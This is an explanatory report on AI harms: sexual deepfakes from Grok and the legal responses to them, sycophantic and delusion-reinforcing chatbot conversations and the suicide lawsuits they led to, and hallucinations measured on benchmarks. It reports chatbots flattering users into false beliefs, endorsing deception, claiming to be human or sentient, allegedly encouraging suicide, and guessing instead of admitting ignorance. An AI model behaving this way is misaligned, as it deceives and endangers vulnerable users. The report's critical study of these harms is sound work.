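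Refusal is the best available safeguard against sexual fakes because it can prevent both the harm of creating the image and any harm that follows. X's experience shows that refusal is feasible, since Grok began to ignore most requests for bikinis within days of the new rule. But the rule was narrow and left gaps. Grok still produced images of people in leotards, the app and website continued as before, and Fontana and colleagues found intimate images of real people on every day of a period that began five weeks later. A broader rule would block more innocent requests, such as those from a swimwear shop, but a general social network loses little by refusing to sexualise photographs of real people.

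A paywall reduces the number of images by excluding most users, regardless of what they want to make. It may also deter some abusers, because a payment is easier to trace than a free account. But it does not protect a woman whose harasser has a subscription, and it lets the company earn money from the feature. It is useful as an emergency measure while engineers repair the safeguards.

Geoblocking, which switches a feature off in particular countries, is even less effective for public images. It restricts requests by the user's location, but the victim may live anywhere, as the Just Security essay pointed out. Users can also hide their location with a virtual private network. Blocking a whole nudification site in one country is more useful because it at least hinders people there who would otherwise find the site through a quick search.

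### Labels and watermarks

Companies can attach a visible label to a generated picture, add a signed record of its origin to the file, or hide a watermark in the picture itself. The signed record is hard to forge, but a screenshot does not copy it.

A simple watermark makes thousands of tiny changes to a picture's brightness, lightening some points and darkening others in a secret pattern. A detector then counts how many points match the pattern. In an illustrative case with 10,000 points, an unmarked picture should match at about 5,000 by chance, and almost always at between 4,800 and 5,200. A picture that matches at 6,000 almost certainly carries the mark, even if compression has damaged some of it. Cropping, redrawing or deliberate tampering can still destroy the pattern, and people who run their own models can leave it out.

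The EU has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on generated content since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers whose systems were already on the market had four more months to add the marks. These rules should help journalists and platforms identify pictures from companies that comply. They are less useful against a determined propagandist, who will choose a tool that leaves no mark. People who grow used to seeing labels may also become more willing to trust a fake that lacks one.

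Labeling sexual images as AI-generated does little to reduce the harm they cause. Grok posted such images in replies from an account that everyone knew was a chatbot's, so their origin was clear, but the women depicted still asked X to remove them.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image, including one made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid report. This deadline could make a real difference to how widely the images circulate. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it quickly removed those reported for breach of copyright. X could evidently act fast when it had a strong legal reason.

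The Act does not prohibit making a fake and keeping it. It covers only pictures that show intimate parts, sexual fluids or sexual acts, which leaves out most of the bikini pictures on X. Victims also have to find an image before they can report it. When a platform removes a post, it needs to delete the underlying file too, or the picture will remain available at its direct URL.

Early evidence on deterrence is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues also mention a study which found that a new American regulation had not suppressed activity on three forums for sexual deepfakes. However, that study appeared in February 2026, before the 48-hour rule took effect, and people on specialised forums are probably more committed than the average user of X.

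### The EU ban on nudification tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to ban systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The EU has been able to enforce both bans since 2 December 2026, with a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

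The ban applies to a website that advertises fake nudes. It also applies to a general image generator if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass those safeguards and correct reported misuse. An occasional failure does not by itself make a product illegal. The law's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, also say that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent legitimate safety testing where national law allows it. This partly protects the testers DiResta and Szóka were worried about.

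The ban defines intimate material narrowly. The recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Many of the three million images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate would therefore be legal under the ban, even though the outcry over Grok helped make the case for it. Exposed buttocks do count as intimate, so the ban may cover some of the skimpiest swimwear. But a company could comply and still let users edit a stranger's photo to show them in a bikini. Lawmakers had a reason to keep the definition narrow, since a wider ban could have applied to virtual fitting rooms and ordinary fashion pictures.

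Nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the first afternoon of this ban's enforcement, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament and described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, which suggests that the ban works first on companies that a European authority can easily reach.

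One afternoon is too soon to judge the ban, but some obstacles to enforcing it will not disappear quickly. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, notes that national authorities are the main enforcers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. The Commission supervises AI built into the largest platforms, including Grok on X. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are the best answer when the EU could enforce its existing platform law more vigorously. This criticism is stronger for X than for small nudification sites, which the duties for very large platforms do not cover.

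Nudification sites depend on larger companies to reach customers. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools. An operator outside Europe may ignore a fine, but it will lose business if app stores remove its product, search engines stop listing it and social networks reject its adverts.

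## Harm through chatbot conversations

A long conversation with a chatbot can harm someone even if no single reply would alarm a stranger. The main concerns are that the chatbot may reinforce a user's false beliefs, make the user dependent on it, or respond badly to suicidal distress.

### How the harm builds up, reply by reply

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues stopped talking when he walked into the office kitchen. The chatbot replies that this must have hurt. It happens again the next day, and he asks whether they could be trying to push him out. The chatbot replies that some workplaces do push people out this way, and lists signs to look for. He returns with five examples, and the chatbot arranges them in a neat timeline headed "Pattern of exclusion". Each reply would be suitable if his colleagues really were pushing him out, but the chatbot cannot find out whether they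 are.

The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which by now includes a confident account of a plot, partly in the model's own words. This makes the next reply more likely to treat the plot as real and less likely to suggest that the user's colleagues were planning his birthday. Training the model on users' approval can have the same effect.

Companion chatbots also play a role, and some say they are human when asked. Andelka Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, put the question to several of them in November 2026. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI answered "I am quite human, I assure you", and a chatbot on a service called Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood". Pi, a chatbot from another service, said it was an AI. Most people would take the Wilde character's answer as a joke, but a lonely user who asks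 in earnest may get the same reply.

Memory carries a premise into later sessions. If the service has stored a note that the man's colleagues are targeting him, starting a new chat doesn't remove that premise. When he asks a week later why his manager moved a meeting, the model may connect the change to the supposed plot.

A friend who heard all this would probably get bored or disagree, and might know the colleagues. A chatbot is available at any hour and never changes the subject. Ghosh et al. argue that the question-and-answer format also hides the fact that users can contest a reply, because chatbots tend to end by offering next steps and seldom indicate that an answer is open to dispute.

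In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked ChatGPT about the number pi. The New York Times reported that over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break internet encryption. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which had not seen the conversation and put the chance that it was true at close to zero. The newspaper then had Gemini and Claude continue the ChatGPT conversation from partway through, and both responded with similar encouragement. This small test suggests that the earlier conversation mattered more than the choice of chatbot.

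### What agreement does to a user's judgement

A simple calculation shows why repeated agreement is persuasive. A rational person updates a belief like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose the man in the office starts out 1% sure of the plot, which is odds of 1 to 99. He assumes that the chatbot, like a sensible adviser, is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each agreement then doubles his odds, and after ten he is about 91% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence of a plot, and he should still be 1% sure.

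Kartik Chandra and colleagues (2026) built a fuller version of this model. In their simulations, even a perfectly rational user who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them could become confident in a false belief. This could happen even when the chatbot said only true things, because it could still select facts that supported the user's view. The simulations show that such a spiral is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens to real people.

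In a study of sycophancy released in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who used the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right, on average, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again.

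Cheng and colleagues measured these changes in people's stated intentions right after one conversation, and did not follow up to see who apologised. But the participants were ordinary adults with ordinary disputes, so the effect does not depend on mental illness.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on political opinions in experiments with 3,285 people. Sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones biased, so they were unlikely to correct for the flattery.

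Researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto looked for the same problem in actual use, with software that classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. This figure measures potential rather than confirmed distortion because the researchers could see what the model wrote but usually not what the user went on to believe or do. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than they did other conversations.

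### OpenAI's estimates of users in difficulty

The most widely quoted figures on distressed users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated the share of its weekly users whose messages showed certain signs. It also reported how often two versions of GPT-5 behaved as it wanted in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, cites from OpenAI's chief executive.

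| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Desired behaviour in tests, earlier GPT-5 | Desired behaviour in tests, October 2025 GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

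Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added up. They describe messages, not diagnoses, and do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Around one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who have such thoughts.

Counting rare events is difficult even with a good classifier. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show suicidal intent, and a classifier finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives but does not give its error rates. The clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

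OpenAI produced the test scores by automatically grading conversations it had chosen for their difficulty, so the scores do not represent everyday error rates. Clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new version than from GPT-4o, an older model involved in many of the lawsuits. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

### Reinforced false beliefs

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Many reported cases involve delusions without other symptoms of psychosis, such as hearing voices.

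Concern that chatbots could cause delusions predates modern AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the therapist chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, observed that brief use could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted by Ghosh and colleagues). He meant the illusion that a simple program understood its users, which is much milder than believing that one's neighbours are spies.

Jared Moore and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories. The researchers used a model to check the logs' 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as whether the writer expressed romantic interest. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Romantic declarations and claims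 of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

The logs show in detail how chatbots responded after someone voiced a delusion. They cannot be used to estimate how common such conversations are, because the researchers selected people who had come to harm. It is also unclear from the logs what made the conversations long. A chatbot that says it loves someone may keep them talking, but a long conversation also leaves more time for the subject of love to come up.

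Health records provide a less selective sample. Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. The true number is probably higher, since a case appears only if a patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Even so, the search found no evidence that such harm is widespread among the patients most at risk.

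Psychosis can also lead to heavy chatbot use. People in a manic episode often sleep little and talk a great deal, and people had delusions involving radio and television long before chatbots existed. Researchers could not ethically test for cause by running a trial that encouraged delusions in patients. There is fairly good evidence that chatbots can strengthen existing delusions, but much weaker evidence that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

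Several lawsuits allege this kind of reinforcement. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one filed in 2026 by a man with bipolar disorder, who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes another, which says ChatGPT validated Stein-Erik Soelberg's belief that his mother, Suzanne Adams, was spying on him. Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed her and then himself in August 2025. If the suit is right, his conversations with ChatGPT contributed to the death of someone who took no part in them.

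### Dependence on a companion

Many people use AI companions without apparent problems. OpenAI limits its concern to patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Frequent use alone does not fit that description.

Surveys suggest that many young people, though far from all, use chatbots for company. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that both children and adults use chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* cites the regulator's finding that 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. More than half of the children who used chatbots did so for homework or hobbies, and 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to.

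A much higher share, 33%, said they had used AI as a companion in Gallup's 2026 survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, but these respondents were older and were asked a different question. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. A survey taken at one time cannot show whether chatbots make young people lonely or loneliness leads them to use chatbots. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also cause both.

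Randomised trials can separate these explanations, but only for the factors that researchers assign at random. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial, which Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues reported in 2025. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or unrestricted).

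By the end of a trial of ChatGPT, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show that ChatGPT caused either change. People assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier at the end than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help compared with text, though the advantage was smaller among heavy users.

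Many reports of the trial led with another result, that people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. Participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, so this result, like a survey's, doesn't establish that heavy use caused either problem. Somebody who was having a bad month may have talked to it more.

Later studies have used better comparisons. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. They found no overall difference between the groups' social lives. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested versions of a model that were more or less relationship-seeking on about 3,500 people in the UK. Participants found the moderately relationship-seeking versions most appealing and became most attached to them. A month of regular use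 brought no detectable benefit to psychological or social health.

Other experiments did find that chatbots relieved loneliness. Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. A week-long study also found that people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. But in a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with about 300 first-year university students, those who messaged a randomly chosen fellow student daily became less lonely, while those who messaged a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote a brief diary entry.

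These results are compatible if a chatbot eases loneliness for an evening but does little to end it. For most adults, a few weeks of moderate use seems neither very harmful nor very helpful. The trials provide little evidence about the users people worry about most, such as a 14-year-old who talks to one character for hours every day over many months, because no such users took part.

A dependent user can also lose the companion because of a business decision. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that it planned to keep operating while it looked for a buyer. Phillips points out that a sale could also give the buyer its large collection of intimate conversations, some with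 very young users.

### Bad responses to suicidal distress

When a user mentions suicide, a chatbot should take it seriously, offer no dangerous information and encourage the user to contact a person who can help. It can fail by missing a hint, agreeing that things are hopeless or discouraging the user from telling their family. It can also fail by ending the conversation so abruptly that someone who has just confided for the first time feels rejected.

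In an early test by the research organisation RAND, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 100 times each, and compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. The chatbots handled the most and least dangerous questions fairly well but were inconsistent with those in between. Fortune (2025) reported the researchers' conclusion that all three needed "further refinement". The models tested are now old, and the test used single questions, so it could not show whether safeguards weaken gradually over a long conversation.

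OpenAI later built a test from long conversations that it considered likely to go wrong, and estimated that its October 2025 models behaved reliably in more than 95% of cases. This is an encouraging result on a hard test, although OpenAI both designed and scored the test itself.

Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said, without being asked directly, that it had stopped them from attempting or thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and people whom Replika had failed may have stopped using it. A four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, gives firmer evidence of benefit. It had 210 participants, and symptoms of depression fell more among those who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list. But Therabot's developers trained it on therapy-style conversations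 and staff watched for emergencies, so the result does not apply to a general assistant or a chatbot that plays a girlfriend.

Nobody has good evidence on whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides overall. Even in a single case, a complete chat log doesn't show what would have happened if the chatbot had written something else.

### *Garcia* and *Raine*

The two best-known lawsuits concern teenage boys. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that October. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, and that in its last messages it urged him to "come home". Those words would be harmless in most romantic fiction, and whether they were dangerous here depended on what he had already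 told the character about his state of mind.

Character Technologies argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. Google, which Garcia also sued because of its ties to the company and its founders, said it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to continue. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

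The case never reached trial, so no court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the companies and Character.AI's two founders agreed to settle the case in January 2026. They also agreed to settle similar cases from families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court papers did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

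Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. In August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and coached him in planning his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The parents also say that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way.

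OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its November 2025 reply, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. A history of suicidal thoughts is directly relevant to causation, though a person who is already at risk can still be pushed further. The number of referrals is less informative, because the same conversation can also contain replies that do serious damage.

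*Raine* is still pending. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it and *Brooks v. OpenAI* among the suits for joint handling in San Francisco. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This early procedural step does not decide who is right.

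*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes more lawsuits, which eight American states filed on a single day in October, four months after Florida filed a similar one. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while ChatGPT encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to make users dependent, though that intention will be harder to prove than the sycophancy.

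### What companion-chatbot laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, and video-game characters that talk only about the game. The law may well cover a general assistant that people also confide in.

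Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could otherwise think it was human. They may not offer the chatbot unless they have a procedure to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break, and it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

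The rule on suicidal thoughts addresses the most urgent danger, but having a procedure does not guarantee that the model will detect an indirect hint late in a long conversation. The disclosure rules are less promising, because Brooks and the people who confided in ELIZA already knew they were talking to software. An on-screen notice might also satisfy the law even if the chatbot continues to claim to be Oscar Wilde. Three hours is a long time for a child to talk to a chatbot without a break, and the duties towards children depend on the operator knowing the user's age.

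SB 243 has no specific rule about delusions or flattering replies. Such a rule would be hard to write because legislators cannot easily define how much agreement is too much. From July 2027, however, operators must report their number of crisis referrals each year, which should give the public its first regular figures from more than one company.

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. It requires reminders every three hours for adults as well as children. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that went further, requiring a reminder after two hours and requiring a human to take over when a user explicitly mentions suicide. A human could notice things that a model misses, but the operator would need enough trained staff to answer at any hour, and users may stop confiding if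 they expect a stranger to read their messages.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have kept from minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm. Newsom said it could amount to a total ban on minors using such products. Such a ban would have protected some children from dangerous conversations, but it would also have excluded those who use a chatbot safely or find it easier to mention a problem to a chatbot first.

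## Harm through hallucinations

A single false answer from a chatbot can cause harm if the user acts on it or repeats it. Hallucinations usually read just like correct answers, so users have to check another source to find the mistake.

### Why rare facts lead to false answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors first to how models learn from text.

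A model learns to spell well because the same patterns recur in millions of documents. Birthdays have no such pattern, since nothing about a person's name indicates the date. The model can only get a birthday right if the date appeared in its training data, preferably many times, as Einstein's did. If someone's birthday appears only once, in an obituary, the model has little to learn it from. But it has still learned that a date follows "She was born on", so it may complete the sentence with a wrong one.

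Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones. In simplified form, they prove that:

error rate in writing ≥ roughly 2 × error rate in sorting

For facts that follow no pattern, they derive a more specific rule:

hallucination rate ≥ roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data

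If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many are missing from the data. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that there are many others they haven't seen.

The rule holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. However, it describes a model that has only learned to predict text, before developers train it as an assistant. It also does not make hallucination inevitable, since a program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Rarity does not explain every case, because models have often invented books and articles even though most real publications appear in many places online. The researchers suggest that this happens because a neural network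 stores titles less reliably than a database.

### Why models guess

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, therefore scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

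Their remedy is to charge for mistakes and to state the charge in the question. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score from guessing is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score only when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The table shows this for a model with a 60% chance of being right.

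| Confidence required (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model ranks higher on accuracy, with 24% of questions right against 22% for a small version of GPT-5. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while the GPT-5 model got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half the questions.

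*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, includes an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered each question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. The other three models also gave fewer correct answers. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the same safeguard improved every model's score, whatever the penalty for wrong answers.

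The experiment shows that a common way of scoring models can make a useful safeguard appear to worsen performance. It does not show how much of the guessing in commercial products comes from competition over test scores. Companies can reward models for abstaining during training whatever the public rankings measure, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models even though most tests still use the old rule. Models may also guess partly because human raters like confident answers. Users seldom say how serious a mistake would be. Someone asking about wine and sleeping tablets needs a more cautious model than someone practising for a pub quiz, but both may ask in the same tone.

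### What a 59% "hallucination rate" means

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how well models recall facts about subjects such as law, health and software. Its most quoted figure is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not answer correctly, so it does not by itself show how often the model is wrong overall. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. If the model answered 60% of the questions correctly (an assumed figure), it would give wrong answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, or about 24% of all questions.

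The rate varies widely between companies. In late October, the firm put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a model can also have a low rate because it answers very few questions. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, though it probably knows far fewer of the answers than the large models.

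The firm's net score is more informative because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as in the t = 0.5 row of the table above. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. Since it answers 79% of the questions correctly, it must get about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%. The model with the highest net score is therefore also among the most likely to guess when it doesn't have the right answer. A researcher who checks every answer may still prefer the model that answers the most questions correctly, but a patient who won't check may be safer with one that declines to answer instead of guessing.

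Models have improved quickly on this test. In November 2025, the best of 40 models scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. OpenAI has also reported progress on its own measure, where the rate fell from 9.4% for the previous model to 2% for GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post first gave these rates as 12.2% and 4.2%, and that the company kept changing them after publication. The improvement is large in both versions, but the revisions are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

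### How an answer goes wrong with sources to hand

Many services now search the web before answering, which reduces hallucination because the model can copy a rare fact instead of recalling it. But Kalai and colleagues point out that grading answers only as right or wrong still favours guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive.

The search may also find an unreliable page. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, which are generated summaries, at the top of its search results in the United States. Soon afterward, one summary advised users to add glue to pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick. The advice came from an old joke on Reddit, which the model had repeated fairly accurately.

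AI systems can also give false answers when all their sources are accurate. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes one form of this error, called entity conflation, in which a system merges facts about two people or companies. Jeffery Battle, an American aerospace consultant, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the case produced no ruling on whether Microsoft was liable.

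*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), the largest recent audit of the feature, measured how often its answers depart from their sources. Software ran 55,393 trending American searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model split these into single factual claims and compared 98,020 of them with the full text of the cited pages.

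| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the claim | 89.0% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for writing *Sinners* |
| No mention of it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |
| A contradiction | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages described a fly-by) |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

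About 11% of claims lacked proper support, and 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. The comparison seems accurate, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 model verdicts they checked. But the software could not read videos and social media posts. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the 11% would fall to about 5%. Weather forecasts also counted as errors when the cited page had changed by the time the software read it.

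Checking a claim against its cited page does not establish whether it is true, since the page may be wrong and an unsupported claim may still be correct. Xu and colleagues scored the sources' credibility separately and found that the websites Google cited were more credible, on average, than the full first page of ordinary results. The top three results alone, however, were slightly more credible than the overview's sources. Better sources did little to make the summaries more faithful, so Google cannot prevent unsupported claims just by choosing better websites.

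### How assistants handle the news

Journalists have tested AI assistants for a wider range of faults. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries on the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and their journalists assessed about 3,000 answers from mid-2025. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death, and Gemini misreported a change to the law on disposable vapes.

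Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, though not all of these answers were false. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. Examples include missing references and claims attributed to a broadcaster that had never made them. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports major accuracy problems in 20%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

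The broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for audiences, and deciding which problems are significant takes judgement. But they also reported progress. In the BBC's part of the test, 37% of answers had significant problems, down from 51% in a study it had published that February, according to ASIS International. The assistants have changed a lot since then, so the results describe mid-2025, not the present. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly.

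Sourcing errors can also damage the reputation of the broadcaster named in the answer, as Apple's false alerts did the BBC's.

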